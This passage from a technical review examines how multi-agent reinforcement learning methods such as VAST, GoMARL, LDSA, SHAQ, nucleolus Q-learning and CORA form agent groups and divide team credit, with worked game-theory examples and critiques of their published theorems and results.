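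The best number of sub-teams varied. A ratio of 1/2 gave faster progress at first in most tests, perhaps because it let training explore more ways of dividing the team. A ratio of 1/4 overtook it in the large warehouse and the large number game, which fits the idea that too many inputs bring the bottleneck back, but 1/2 remained better in the 80-a-side battles. The ratio sets only an upper limit on the number of sub-teams. When VAST learned its own assignment rule in these battles, with up to 20 sub-teams available, it used only a few.

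Sub-teams chosen at random at every step clearly beat the best rival in the large warehouse and the number game, and matched it in battle. Much of VAST's advantage must therefore come from having fewer inputs, regardless of which agents are grouped together. The learned rule did best overall, though in battle a fixed division by agent number did about as well. In one battle, the learned rule separated agents close to the enemy from those further away, added a third sub-team when the armies clashed, and dropped it once most of the enemy were dead. It grouped agents by how much danger they were in rather than by which enemies they were fighting.

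### Agents that leave a group

VAST needs a limit on the number of sub-teams to be set in advance. GoMARL, introduced in *Automatic Grouping for Efficient Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zang, He and colleagues, 2023), finds the number during training. It starts with all agents in one group and moves out those that seem to contribute little. GoMARL needed an extra reward to win any of the StarCraft battles in CTC.

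A small network for each agent $i$ turns the agent's history into a vector of mixing weights $w_i$. Leaving out bias and activation terms, the value of group $g$ is

$$v_g = \sum_{i \in g} w_i\, Q_i, \qquad Q_g = u(s_g) \cdot v_g$$

where $s_g$ summarises the group's current state and $u$ is a network that turns this summary into a second layer of weights. Another mixing network then combines the group values into $Q_{tot}$, using the group summaries and the full state. Training adds a penalty on the size of the $w_i$, which pushes weights that do little towards zero.

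At a fixed interval during training, GoMARL compares the size of each agent's weights with its group's average. An agent below 70% of the average moves to the next group, or starts a new one if it was in the last. Suppose the four fire crews are in one group and have weights of size 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The average is 0.75 and the cut-off is 0.525, so crew 4 leaves and starts its own group. The remaining crews have an average of 0.9 and a cut-off of 0.63, so they stay together. Crew 4 also stays in its group, because the weight size of an agent on its own always equals the group's average.

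Crew 4 can't return to the first group, even if later training makes it useful there. Another crew can join crew 4 only if its weight falls below the first group's cut-off. Zang and colleagues state that agents that belong together won't end up in different groups, but the rule doesn't guarantee this. The rule also groups agents by their weights alone, although only the product $w_i Q_i$ enters the group's value. An agent with half another's weight and twice its estimates contributes just as much.

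Agents in the same group share a group value, and training also pushes them to act alike. All agents use the same network parameters except in their final layers, where an encoded summary of each agent generates the weights. Training makes these summaries similar within a group and different between groups. Similar behaviour within a group is therefore not evidence that its members belonged together in the first place.

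Zang and colleagues ran GoMARL on six hard StarCraft maps, five times each. It beat a carefully tuned QMIX on four and roughly matched it on the other two. On the map with the most units (ten), GoMARL's mixing network was smaller, with about 74,000 parameters compared with QMIX's 85,000. GoMARL did much worse on one of the hardest maps without its specialised agent networks, so the grouping alone doesn't explain its lead.

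The researchers also kept GoMARL's networks but replaced its changing groups with fixed ones. In a battle of three Stalkers and five Zealots against a slightly larger army, GoMARL's learned groups matched the two unit types exactly, and fixing those groups from the start worked nearly as well. Three groups that each mixed the types worked badly. On the ten-unit map, though, the learned groups did better than groups divided by type.

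On a map called corridor, six Zealots face 24 weaker Zerglings and can win only by luring most of them away. In one recorded battle, agents 1 and 2 sacrificed themselves as bait while the other four killed the enemies left behind. GoMARL had put the two decoys in one group and the rest in another, which looks very much like two coalitions. The survivors then repeated the tactic, drawing off a few enemies at a time. Although this changed how the agents divided the work, their groups stayed the same because GoMARL changes groups only during training.

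In a football example, GoMARL grouped four attackers as {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Agent 2 passed to agent 1, who passed to agent 3. The goalkeeper saved agent 3's shot, and agent 4 scored from the rebound. Zang and colleagues point to the good coordination within each pair, but the goal also depended on coordination between the pairs, when agent 1 passed to agent 3.

### Agents that choose a group at every step

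*LDSA* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lets agents change group during an episode. It learns four vectors of 64 numbers each, and every agent picks one of them at every time step. Yang and colleagues call the vectors subtasks, but they are closer to roles, because they have no entities of their own and all use the same team reward.

LDSA learns four vectors and uses a network to encode each agent's history as another vector of the same length. It scores the four vectors against the agent's vector and turns the scores into probabilities, as ALMA's proposal network does for subtasks. During training the agent draws its choice from these probabilities, and afterwards it always picks the most probable vector. Another network turns the chosen vector into the final layer of the agent's policy, so agents that choose the same vector share those weights. The agents' value estimates then go into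 an ordinary QMIX mixing network.

Training includes two penalties. One keeps the four vectors apart, and the other limits how much an agent's choice probabilities differ between consecutive steps, so that agents don't change their choice too often. Without either penalty, LDSA did worse than QMIX on the three maps where Yang and colleagues tested this, and the first penalty mattered more.

LDSA's median win rate, averaged over 14 StarCraft maps, was about seven percentage points higher than the best alternative's. It led by at least 15 points on three of the hardest maps, while LDSA and QMIX did about equally well on easy maps. Giving QMIX as many parameters as LDSA didn't improve its results. RODE, another competing method, ran without the hand-written rules that normally keep movement available to its roles, so LDSA's lead over RODE is weak evidence that LDSA is the better method.

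Choosing vectors at random removed much of LDSA's advantage. VAST could work with random sub-teams because an agent's sub-team doesn't affect how it acts. In LDSA, a random choice gives an agent different policy weights from one step to the next, and every set of weights has to learn every part of the job.

Yang and colleagues also show a battle on the corridor map. At step 3, agents 1 and 4 act as bait. By step 64 both are dead, and agent 2, now the healthiest, draws out a few enemies, which agents 3, 5 and 6 help it kill. LDSA can follow this change in the agents' tasks, but GoMARL's fixed groups can't.

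Even so, its groups differ from the coalitions. Two of the four vectors are both used to concentrate fire on enemies. Healthy agents pick one and injured agents the other, so two Zealots attacking the same Zergling can be in different groups. The two dead agents share a group although they are doing nothing.

### Sharing weights with agents that act alike

Some methods group agents only to share network weights, and these groups may not match the groups that work together. Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, give the example of robots that run a restaurant. All the cooks have to learn to chop ingredients, so they can learn faster with one network. Waiters and cooks have almost no tasks in common, so a network shared by both has to learn two unrelated jobs. But a cook works with the waiter who serves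 the cook's dishes, while two cooks may never work on the same meal.

Their method, SePS, forms groups once, before reinforcement learning begins:

1. All agents act at random and record what they see and what rewards they get.
2. An encoder receives only an agent's number and produces a short vector.
3. A decoder combines this vector with the agent's observation and action to predict its next observation and reward. As the decoder already has the observation and action, the vector only needs to contain what is particular to the agent.
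4. A clustering program groups agents with similar vectors, and each group trains one network.

An alternative is to give one shared network each agent's number. In a test where agents had to find landmarks of their own colour, this method's performance fell sharply with as few as three colours, even when Christianos and colleagues enlarged the network in proportion to the number of colours. SePS worked with up to 200 agents. *GradPS*, from 2025, instead keeps one network and copies neurons whose updates from different agents cancel out.

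SePS can't adapt if agents start to behave differently later. *DyPS* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2024) chooses new groups at the start of each episode and keeps them until it ends. It encodes each agent's past states, actions and rewards, along with how each group's network behaves, and trains a selector to match agents with networks. The selector's reward is the total reward for the episode.

In a test with ride-hailing data from Chengdu, each of 100 agents managed the drivers in one area of the city. DyPS met 35% of ride requests, compared with 24% for the best alternative and 23% for SePS. It worked best with four groups, which matched the four combinations of many or few cars and many or few orders. Two areas in the same group could be at opposite ends of the city and never exchange a driver.

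### Splitting and merging by similarity

HAG-PS comes closest to the merge and split rules for coalitions, although it too groups agents to share weights. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Mobility Resource Allocation with Hierarchical Adaptive Grouping*, Nooshi and He (2025) arrange agents in large groups that share the early layers of a network, and smaller groups within them that share the final layers. Each agent also has its own short learned vector, so members of the same group can act differently.

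After each episode, a network encodes agent $j$'s recent states, actions and rewards as $z_j$. The method averages these codes to get the centre $\mu_g$ of each small group $g$ and measures how far the members diverge from it:

$$D_g = \frac{1}{|g|} \sum_{j \in g} \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\,\mathrm{KL}(z_j \,\|\, \mu_g) + \mathrm{KL}(\mu_g \,\|\, z_j)\,\bigr]$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The rules are:

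- **Split:** if $D_g > D_{\text{split}}$ and the group has more than $S_{\min}$ members, divide it in two by clustering the codes. Both halves start with the old group's final layers.
- **Merge:** if two small groups $a$ and $b$ belong to the same large group and $\mathrm{KL}(\mu_a \| \mu_b) + \mathrm{KL}(\mu_b \| \mu_a) < \tau_{\text{merge}}$, join them and keep the larger one's final layers.

Nooshi and He give no numerical values for $D_{\text{split}}$ or $\tau_{\text{merge}}$, and badly chosen values could make a group split and merge forever. In the simplest case, the codes are bell curves of width 1 on a line, with half the members at distance $d$ to the left of the centre and half at distance $d$ to the right. Then $D_g = d^2/2$, and the sum in the merge rule is $4d^2$ for the two new halves. If $\tau_{\text{merge}}$ is more than eight times $D_{\text{split}}$, then for some values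 of $d$ the halves meet the merge condition as soon as the group splits.

The number of episodes until the next regrouping depends on a running average $\bar D$ of the divergence within groups:

$$\Delta = \max\bigl(1,\ \lceil 8\, e^{-3(\bar D - 0.02)} \rceil\bigr)$$

With these settings, the method regroups after two episodes at $\bar D = 0.5$, after seven at $\bar D = 0.1$ and after nine at $\bar D = 0$. Divergence can't be negative, so nine episodes is the longest interval the formula can give. A settled team therefore regroups almost as often as at the starting interval of eight, although Nooshi and He allow intervals of up to 64 episodes and expect regrouping to become infrequent once behaviour settles.

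The HAG-PS experiments used a simulation built from 1.2 million New York bike-share trips taken in January 2024. Agents managed areas of one square kilometre and moved bikes to or from neighbouring areas.

| Method | Demand served (%) |
|---|---|
| One network for all agents | 43.84 |
| A separate network for each agent | 51.18 |
| SePS | 64.77 |
| DyPS | 69.09 |
| HAG-PS without the two-level grouping | 73.23 |
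| HAG-PS without splitting and merging | 75.10 |
| HAG-PS with a fixed regrouping interval | 76.07 |
| HAG-PS | 77.21 |

HAG-PS served 8.1 percentage points more of the demand than DyPS. When it couldn't split or merge groups, it still served 6.0 points more, so splitting and merging added 2.1 points. Nooshi and He call the results preliminary and don't report how much they varied between runs, so the 2.1 points could be due to chance.

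### Acting alike and working together

Each method uses its groups for something different:

| Method | What decides the groups | When groups can change | What members share |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAST | A random, fixed, position-based or learned rule | Every step, in training | One input to the mixing function |
| GoMARL | Size of each agent's mixing weights | At fixed intervals in training | A group value, and similar final layers |
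| LDSA | Match between an agent's history and a learned vector | Every step | The policy's final layer |
| SePS | Predicted observations and rewards | Never | A whole network |
| DyPS | Encoded trajectories and a trained selector | Between episodes | A whole network |
| HAG-PS | Divergence of encoded trajectories | Between episodes | Early or final layers |

Most of these methods group agents that behave alike or contribute similarly to the team's value, which can be a poor guide to which agents are working together. Two crews that each put out a shed fire alone have nearly identical histories, even though they belong to different coalitions. At the warehouse fire, a crew that pumps water and one that climbs ladders act very differently but need each other. In the bike test, an area with too many bikes helps a neighbour by sending some over. A method that groups similar trajectories is likely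 to separate these two agents, because one sends and the other receives.

In *SIGMA*, Li (August 2026) tested whether inferred groups reflect cooperation. SIGMA groups StarCraft units with similar current observations, regroups them periodically during a battle, and gives each unit a pooled summary of what its group sees. This makes teams much less sensitive to faulty sensors. In a battle of eight Marines against nine, with heavy noise added to every observation, SIGMA won 94% of the time, while another grouping method, HYGMA, won 24% and QMIX won 16%.

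Li then measured how much noise changed each agent's Q-values, with the noise drawn separately for each agent. With five Marines against six, the changes had an average correlation of 0.31 between agents in the same group and 0.08 between agents in different groups. In the larger battle, the figures were closer, at 0.35 and 0.27. Random groups of the same sizes showed almost no such difference, and Li takes this as evidence that SIGMA's groups correspond to cooperation among the agents.

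Two simpler explanations are possible. Agents with similar observations give the network similar inputs, so noise may affect their Q-values strongly at the same moments even if they never help each other. And if the Q-values come from SIGMA's own network, noise in one member's observation reaches the other members through the pooled summary. Comparing against random groups rules out chance, but not these two explanations. A more convincing test would compare similar-looking agents that attack the same enemy with similar-looking agents that attack different ones.

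Another approach is to ask how much a team could lose by separating two agents. Wang, Cao and Tang (2026), in *Reachability-Certified Subteam Decomposition for Locally Interacting Multi-Agent MDPs*, calculate this before any planning or learning. For agents $i$ and $j$, they take the earliest step $\tau_{ij}$ at which the two could come within range of each other, given their top speeds, and a limit $\lambda_{ij}$ on the reward they could jointly gain or lose per step:

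$$q_{ij} = \frac{\lambda_{ij}\,\gamma^{\tau_{ij}}}{1 - \gamma}$$

With $\lambda_{ij} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, separating two agents already in range puts up to 10 points at risk, compared with about 1.2 for two agents that can't meet for 20 steps. Let $B$ be the sum of $q_{ij}$ over all separated pairs. If each sub-team plans perfectly but ignores rewards that involve other sub-teams, the whole team earns at most $2B$ less than under the best joint plan. VAST and GoMARL give no such guarantee in advance.

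The bound covers how much two agents could affect each other's rewards, so a pair can have a high $q_{ij}$ and never cooperate. In tests with 8 to 20 agents, dividing the team by this measure did better than dividing it by distance, but not clearly better than dividing it evenly. The method also requires rewards that come from single agents or pairs, so it can't represent a warehouse fire that takes at least three crews to put out.

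## Credit assignment when membership changes

However an algorithm groups its agents, it usually learns from a single shared reward, which doesn't show which agents earned it. Suppose crew 4 is alone at the shed while the other crews fight the warehouse fire, and every crew gets a point for each fire put out. If crew 4 is idle when the warehouse fire goes out, Q-learning raises crew 4's estimate of the value of doing nothing.

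Such accidents average out only over many episodes. Suppose the warehouse fire has an even chance of going out on a given step whatever crew 4 does, and hosing the shed puts out the shed fire 20% of the time. If crew 4 received only the shed's reward, it would need to try hosing and idling about 16 times each before the difference in average reward exceeded two standard errors. With the team reward, it would need about 66 tries of each, or more than 500 if ten other fires were burning instead of one.

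ALMA avoids most of this noise by giving each coalition the reward from its own subtask. This works well as long as agents stay in the same coalition.

### The crew that leaves early

Suppose all four crews start at the warehouse, which needs only three. Crew 4 helps for four steps and then leaves for the shed. The other three put out the warehouse fire at step 6, and crew 4 puts out the shed fire at step 9. If crew 4 had stayed until step 6, the warehouse fire would have gone out no sooner, but the shed fire would have lasted until step 11.

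Let each fire be worth 10 points, with a discount factor of 0.9. Seen from step 1, the warehouse is then worth $0.9^5 \times 10 = 5.90$. Crew 4's credit for its first step depends on the rule:

| Crew 4 is credited with | Leaves after step 4 | Stays until step 6 |
|---|---|---|
| The team reward | 10.21 | 9.39 |
| Rewards of the subtask it is working on when they arrive | 4.30 | 9.39 |
| The warehouse's reward, as if it never left | 5.90 | 5.90 |

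Under the second rule, crew 4 gets no reward for four steps of useful work, and it earns more by waiting at a fire that no longer needs it. The team reward ranks the two choices correctly, but it is as noisy as described above.

ALMA's published equation corresponds to the last row, because it treats the allocation as permanent. On the step when crew 4 leaves, the learning target still uses the warehouse's value with crew 4 present. The appendix by Iqbal and colleagues lists rewards, networks and settings, but no rule for an agent just reassigned. Taken literally, the equation would give crew 4 the same credit even if the warehouse burned down because the crew left.

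This is sensible because the controller decided to move crew 4, which only chose how to use its hose. The controller learns from the team's reward, so losing the warehouse lowers its estimate for that allocation without changing what crew 4 has learned about fighting fires.

The problem is also milder in ALMA's games than in this example, because most rewards there come before the end. Agents earn reward in SaveTheCity whenever a building's health rises, and in StarCraft for damage as well as kills, so an agent that leaves early has already received some of its credit. When Iqbal and colleagues varied the time between allocations in the battles with outnumbered Stalkers and Zealots, even the most extreme settings did better than the best rival method. This result is reassuring about frequent reassignment, but the test doesn't separate the effect on credit from the interval's other effects.

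ALMA can separate the two decisions because it has a controller and a reward for each subtask. If agents choose their own coalitions and receive only a team reward, the learning algorithm has to divide that reward among them.

### Excess, core and nucleolus

Game theorists have several ways to divide a total. Let $x_i$ be agent $i$'s payoff, with all payoffs adding up to the value of the full team. The excess of a coalition $C$ is the difference between what it could get alone and what its members receive:

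$$e(C, x) = v(C) - \sum_{i \in C} x_i$$

A positive excess means the members would do better on their own. Three solutions build on this:

- The **core** contains every division in which no coalition has a positive excess. It can be empty.
- The **least core** contains the divisions that make the largest excess as small as possible, leaving out the empty coalition and the full team, whose excess is always zero.
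- The **nucleolus**, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, goes further. It makes the largest excess as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on down the list. Exactly one division survives.

Take three agents that are worth nothing alone. Agents 1 and 2 are worth 8 together, the other two pairs are worth nothing, and all three are worth 10. The table gives the excess of each coalition under four divisions of the 10 points:

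| Coalition | Equal shares (3.33, 3.33, 3.33) | Shapley (4.67, 4.67, 0.67) | (1, 8, 1) | Nucleolus (4.5, 4.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | −3.33 | −4.67 | −1 | −4.5 |
| {2} | −3.33 | −4.67 | −8 | −4.5 |
| {3} | −3.33 | −0.67 | −1 | −1 |
| {1,2} | 1.33 | −1.33 | −1 | −1 |
| {1,3} | −6.67 | −5.33 | −2 | −5.5 |
| {2,3} | −6.67 | −5.33 | −9 | −5.5 |

Equal shares are outside the core because they give agents 1 and 2 a total of 6.67, and the pair could get 8 by themselves. The other three divisions are in the core. No division can bring the largest excess below −1, because whatever agent 3 gains, the pair {1,2} loses. The least core therefore gives agent 3 exactly 1 and lets agents 1 and 2 share the other 9 in any way that leaves each with at least 1. It includes (1, 8, 1), which gives agent 2 eight times as much as agent 1 even though the two are interchangeable. The nucleolus excludes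 this division only in its later steps, because the third-largest excess is −4.5 at the nucleolus and −1 at (1, 8, 1).

If each fire is worth one point, any coalition of one, two or three fire crews is worth 1, and all four crews together are worth 2. The core of this game is empty because each crew would need at least 1 point, which it can earn alone, and there are only 2 points to divide. The least core gives each crew half a point.

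These solutions come from games in which members can leave if their share is too small, but a division of credit affects learning agents only through the value estimates they use to choose actions. The core is also an odd choice for making a team split, because under a core division no part of the team gains by leaving the grand coalition.

### Shapley values in Q-learning

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *SHAQ*, use the Shapley value, an agent's average contribution over all orders of joining, to divide the team's value during Q-learning. They train the agents' estimates to reduce this error:

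$$\Delta = R + \gamma \sum_i \max_{a'_i} Q_i(s', a'_i) - \sum_i \delta_i(s, a_i)\, Q_i(s, a_i)$$

The factor $\delta_i$ is 1 if agent $i$ took the action with its highest estimated value. Otherwise it is a learned number of at least 1, which lowers the estimate for that action. To compute this number, the algorithm randomly samples coalitions the agent could have joined, averages their members' estimates, and passes the result to a small network along with the agent's own estimate. Sampling avoids evaluating every coalition. If every $\delta_i$ were 1, SHAQ would be the same as VDN.

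The theory assumes that any two separate coalitions are worth at least as much together as apart. The fire crews break this assumption, because two lone crews are worth 1 each but only 1 together. Wang and colleagues also state that their version of the Shapley value is always in the core under this condition, which isn't true. If any two of three agents are worth 8 together and all three are worth 10, the condition holds, but the Shapley value gives each pair 6.67, less than the 8 it is worth. Convexity, a stronger condition that also restricts how coalitions with members in common combine, would put the Shapley value in the core.

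Oddly, the theory also gives every agent the same credit once they all act optimally. In the game above, each agent would get 3.33, and this division is neither the Shapley division nor in the core.

SHAQ nevertheless worked well in practice. It solved a predator-prey game at every tested penalty for trying to capture prey alone, and in StarCraft it beat all the other methods on every map but one. In a snapshot of the predator-prey game, its credits had a sensible order. Two predators capturing a prey got 4.29 and 4.06, two beside a prey but not capturing it got 3.29 and 3.12, and two far from any prey got 2.47 and 2.84. The last two got credit before doing anything useful because the values include future captures.

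SHAQ divides credit only within the grand coalition. For future work, Wang and colleagues suggest forming coalitions and assigning credit at the same time.

### Nucleolus Q-learning

Li and colleagues attempt this with nucleolus Q-learning. They argue that credit based on a single grand coalition gives agents no encouragement to form smaller ones, and that the nucleolus does so because it takes account of what every coalition could achieve independently. In their method, an agent's payoff is its individual Q-value, and a learned function $V$ takes the place of the coalition value:

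$$e(C, Q) = \max_{\mathbf{a}_C} V(s, \mathbf{a}_C) - \sum_{i \in C} Q_i(s, a_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_C$ is the joint action of the members of $C$. The nucleolus Q-value is the division of the team's Q-value that makes the sorted list of excesses as small as possible, as in the original nucleolus. It has its own version of the Q-learning equation:

$$Q^*(s, \mathbf{a}) = w(s, \mathbf{a})\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[R + \gamma \max_{D,\, \mathbf{u}} \sum_{j} Q^*_{D,j}(s', u_j)\Bigr]$$

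The vector $w$ holds each agent's share, and the sum runs over all agents $j$. The maximum covers every coalition structure $D$ as well as every joint action $\mathbf{u}$ at the next step, and Li and colleagues note that a search this large would normally make Q-learning fail. Their first theorem is meant to remove the search over structures. It has two parts:

1. Each agent's Q-value is higher in the optimal coalition structure than in any other.
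2. The structure that results from the optimal actions is itself optimal.

The second part is close to true by definition, because an agent's action in the EC-POMDP determines its coalition. Choosing the best joint action therefore also chooses the structure, so the algorithm can drop $D$ from the maximum and search over actions alone, as VDN does.

The first part is false in general, as a counterexample not from the paper shows. Suppose that in a team of four agents, a coalition of two or three is worth 6 if it contains agents 1 and 2, or agents 1, 3 and 4. All other coalitions smaller than the full team are worth nothing. One structure earns the team 9 points and a better one earns it 12. The nucleolus divides the 9 as (5.5, 1.5, 1, 1) and the 12 as (5, 3, 2, 2), so agent 1 gets less in the better structure. The algorithm can still work because it needs only the second part. The claim that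 no agent has a reason to leave the optimal structure is harder to defend.

The second theorem states that learning converges to the optimal nucleolus Q-value if

$$\sum_i \max_{a_i} w_i(s, a_i) \le \frac{1}{\gamma + \lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight that the algorithm gives to the largest excess. SHAQ's condition is similar but has $1/\gamma$ on the right. The extra $\lambda$ makes a big difference. The agents' shares have to add up to 1 if they divide the team's value exactly, so the left side is at least 1 and $\lambda$ can be at most $1 - \gamma$. With a discount factor of 0.99, that is 0.01. The theorem covers the method only when the excess has very little influence on learning.

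### From the definition to the algorithm

Working out a full nucleolus at every step would be expensive, so the algorithm uses only the largest excess:

$$\xi(s, \mathbf{a}) = \max_{\mathbf{a}_C} \Bigl[V(s, \mathbf{a}_C) - \sum_{i \in C} Q_i(s, a_i)\Bigr]$$

It trains three things at different speeds:

1. **The coalition-value network $V$** learns fastest. Its input is the full state and the actions of the coalition's members, with one slot per agent and placeholders for agents outside the coalition.
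2. **The agents' Q-networks**, together with the network that produces the shares $w$, learn more slowly. Their target is the usual one plus $\lambda\xi$.
3. **The multiplier $\lambda$** changes most slowly, by the rule $\lambda \leftarrow \lambda - \eta\,\xi$, where $\eta$ is a small learning rate.

Even if this worked perfectly, minimising the largest excess would give a division in the least core, which need not be the nucleolus. In the three-agent game, (1, 8, 1) has the same largest excess as (4.5, 4.5, 1). The result might not even be in the least core, because Li and colleagues count all $2^n$ coalitions, including the empty one. Its excess is always zero, so the largest excess is zero for every division in the core, including (8, 0, 2), which gives agent 2 nothing.

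The signs are a more serious problem. The normal way to maximise a total while keeping $\xi$ at or below zero is to subtract $\lambda\xi$ from the total and raise $\lambda$ while $\xi$ is positive. Li and colleagues print the opposite signs, adding $\lambda\xi$ and lowering $\lambda$ when $\xi$ is positive. The two signs are consistent with each other, so this doesn't look like a single misprint, but together they enforce the reverse constraint, that at least one coalition could do as well or better alone.

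The plus sign does make some sense in the learning target. If a coalition's members get too little credit, the extra term raises the target, the agents' estimates rise, and the excess shrinks. But the term mainly inflates the team's total instead of moving credit from agent 3 to agents 1 and 2. It also shrinks when it is most needed, because a positive excess drives $\lambda$ towards zero. Li and colleagues' code may differ from the printed equations, but as printed, the algorithm has no evident way of finding the nucleolus.

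It is also unclear how the algorithm finds the maximum over coalitions. The formula shows a maximum over actions, and the pseudocode has no step that loops over coalitions. Each agent's Q-network supplies its action, so one pass through $V$ per coalition would be enough. Eight agents would need 256 passes per time step, which is feasible, but 24 agents would need almost 17 million. Li and colleagues leave the computational burden of finding the nucleolus in larger teams to future work.

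Finally, $V$ must be learned. The environment gives one team reward, so training can only compare that reward with the sum of $V$ over the coalitions that formed. If the warehouse and shed fires go out on the same step, the error is zero whether $V$ assigns one point to each coalition or both points to the shed crew. Repeated experience with different combinations of coalitions can help separate their contributions, but this is the original credit problem with coalitions in place of agents. $V$ gets no direct training on coalitions that never form, although their values still count in the maximum.

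### Results in predator-prey and StarCraft

In the predator-prey test, with eight predators and four prey, nucleolus Q-learning learned quickly, but QMIX had the best final performance, catching the prey in about 25 turns. VDN also learned quickly and varied less between runs, but its final performance was moderate.

The StarCraft results are better. Li and colleagues describe these approximate final win rates, in per cent. OW-QMIX is a version of QMIX that gives some joint actions more weight in training.

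| Map | Nucleolus | QMIX | VDN | OW-QMIX | SHAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots on each side | near 100 | 80 | 85 | near 100 | 45 |
| 2 Colossi v 64 Zerglings | near 100 | 80 | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| 3 Stalkers v 5 Zealots | near 100 | near 100 | near 100 | near 100 | under 60 |
| 5 Marines v 6 | near 100 | near 100 | under 40 | under 40 | 70 |
| 8 Marines v 9 | 80 | 40 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
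| Corridor (6 Zealots v 24 Zerglings) | over 90 | under 20 | 80 | under 20 | under 20 |

Nucleolus Q-learning matched or beat every other method on all six maps, and often learned faster. Its lead was clearest on the map with eight Marines against nine. On the corridor map, it won over 90% of battles. VDN won about 80% even though it does not model coalitions, while the other three methods each won less than 20%.

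Li and colleagues suggest that their method does best on the lopsided maps because outnumbered agents need to form small, dispersed coalitions. The results fit this explanation only loosely. Five Marines against six is barely lopsided, and the gain is small on the most lopsided map, which has two Colossi against 64 Zerglings. They attribute that small gain to two agents being unable to form many coalitions, which is true, but this leaves the corridor map as the main support for their explanation.

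The weak results for SHAQ should also be treated with caution. Wang and colleagues found that SHAQ beat QMIX on the map with three Stalkers and five Zealots, but in Li and colleagues' tests SHAQ was the only method that didn't come close to 100%. The two teams used different code and training schedules, and Li and colleagues' runs were fairly short, at 0.5 to 2.5 million steps. A method's rank can evidently depend a good deal on these choices.

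A more direct test would have been to run the same networks with $\lambda$ fixed at zero. If the win rates stayed the same, the excess term would have contributed nothing. Li and colleagues don't report this comparison, so their results show that the full method performs well, but not that the nucleolus is the reason.

Coalitions seem to form in some of the battles shown. On the corridor map, two Zealots draw off most of the enemy while the other four fight in two pairs. The survivors then join up and wear down the remaining enemies. On the map with two Stalkers and three Zealots, the team divides into three coalitions, regroups, and finally attacks the last enemy Stalkers together.

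Li and colleagues identified these coalitions from recordings, mainly by looking at which units attack the same enemy. The algorithm doesn't output them. The rule doesn't strictly cover one "coalition", which is a single Stalker still looking for a target. Decoys also aren't unique to nucleolus-based credit assignment, since teams trained with GoMARL and LDSA used them on the corridor map too.

### Credit for many subsets at once

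A newer method keeps the idea that coalitions should receive at least what they could achieve, but changes what it measures. CORA, which Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core*, introduced, works with advantages instead of total values. An advantage is how much better an action is than what the agents would normally do. For a coalition $C$, it is

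$$A_C(s, \mathbf{a}_C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[Q(s, \mathbf{a}_C, \mathbf{a}_{\text{others}})\bigr] - V(s)$$

where the members of $C$ take the actions they actually chose, the others act according to their current policies, and $V(s)$ is now the team's expected return from state $s$. This avoids two of the difficulties above. The coalition's value no longer depends on pretending that outsiders don't exist, and one estimate of the team's return is enough to compute it for any coalition, so there is no separate coalition-value network to train on ambiguous rewards.

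CORA then looks for individual advantages $A_i$ that add up to the team's advantage and satisfy

$$\sum_{i \in C} A_i \ge A_C - \epsilon$$

for each coalition it considers. It makes the slack $\epsilon$ small, which guarantees an answer even if the core is empty, and adds a penalty for uneven credit. Standard optimisation software can solve this problem quickly.

Ji and colleagues illustrate CORA with two agents. Agent 1's new action is worth +5 if agent 2 behaves as usual, and agent 2's new action is worth −5 if agent 1 behaves as usual. The two new actions together are worth −5. A shared advantage of −5 would discourage both actions. CORA instead gives agent 1 a credit of +2.5 and agent 2 a credit of −7.5, so agent 1 keeps trying its good action even though the team did badly. Each credit is 2.5 below the value of that agent's action alone, which is the smallest slack possible here.

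With three agents, the same rule protects pairs. In Ji and colleagues' example, all three new actions together are worth −2, but agents 2 and 3 would gain 5 if agent 1 acted as usual. One acceptable division they give is (−4, 1, 1), with a slack of 4. The smallest possible slack is 3.33, which gives about (−3.67, 1.33, 0.33). Both divisions give agents 2 and 3 positive credit for a promising combination, even though agent 1's new action made the total negative.

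If the values in the earlier three-agent game were advantages, CORA would need no slack, and with a small penalty on unevenness it would choose (4, 4, 2), the most even division in the core. This division also differs from the nucleolus, but unlike (1, 8, 1), it treats agents 1 and 2 alike.

Advantages also help with the crew that leaves early. Suppose crew 4's hosing at step 4 puts out the warehouse fire at step 6 instead of step 7, and crew 4 currently hoses half the time. Ignoring the shed, the expected return from step 4 is 8.1 if the crew hoses and 7.29 if it doesn't, so hosing has an advantage of about 0.4. Crew 4 can receive that credit at step 4, before the fire is out, regardless of where it goes next. COMA (2018) had already used this kind of comparison for single agents, though its credits don't generally add up to the team's total.

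CORA depends on good estimates of the team's return for combinations of actions that may be rare in training. An estimate that is much too high would push credit towards a bad combination, so CORA trains two estimates and uses the lower one. It also considers only a random sample of coalitions at each update, which reduces computation but can miss an important coalition. Ji and colleagues prove a guarantee for this approximation and report that CORA outperformed the methods they compared it with in tests including StarCraft, simulated football and robot control.

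CORA treats any subset of agents as a coalition. Crew 1 at the warehouse and crew 4 at the shed are a coalition, and so are the three crews at the warehouse. This means there is no membership list to update when a crew moves, but CORA also never determines which crews are working together.

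## Detecting coalitions in trained agents

An observer has to infer which agents are working together from what they do, how their rewards are linked, or what happens inside their networks, because training doesn't record coalition membership.

The simplest evidence of a coalition is a common target, which Li and colleagues used to identify coalitions in recordings of StarCraft battles. But agents with the same target may not be cooperating. Two fire crews, for example, may hose opposite sides of a warehouse without knowing about each other, and neither would act differently if the other left. A coalition member may also never act on the target directly, like a third crew that pumps the others' water from a river two streets away. *Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that looks for the team relationships that best explain the agents' actions.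 In simple spatial games, it finds them after a few observations.

Linked rewards are a second kind of evidence for a coalition. If a fire needs three crews, each crew's success depends on the other two. However, agents that could gain by cooperating don't always cooperate. A shared team reward also links every agent to every other, and two rivals that need the same hydrant affect each other's rewards too.

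The third kind is information in the agents' internal states. If the warehouse crews keep track of one another, the activity in crew 1's network should help predict the activity in crew 2's. This might expose a coalition before its members visibly act together. But the same link appears if both crews merely hear the same alarm on the radio.

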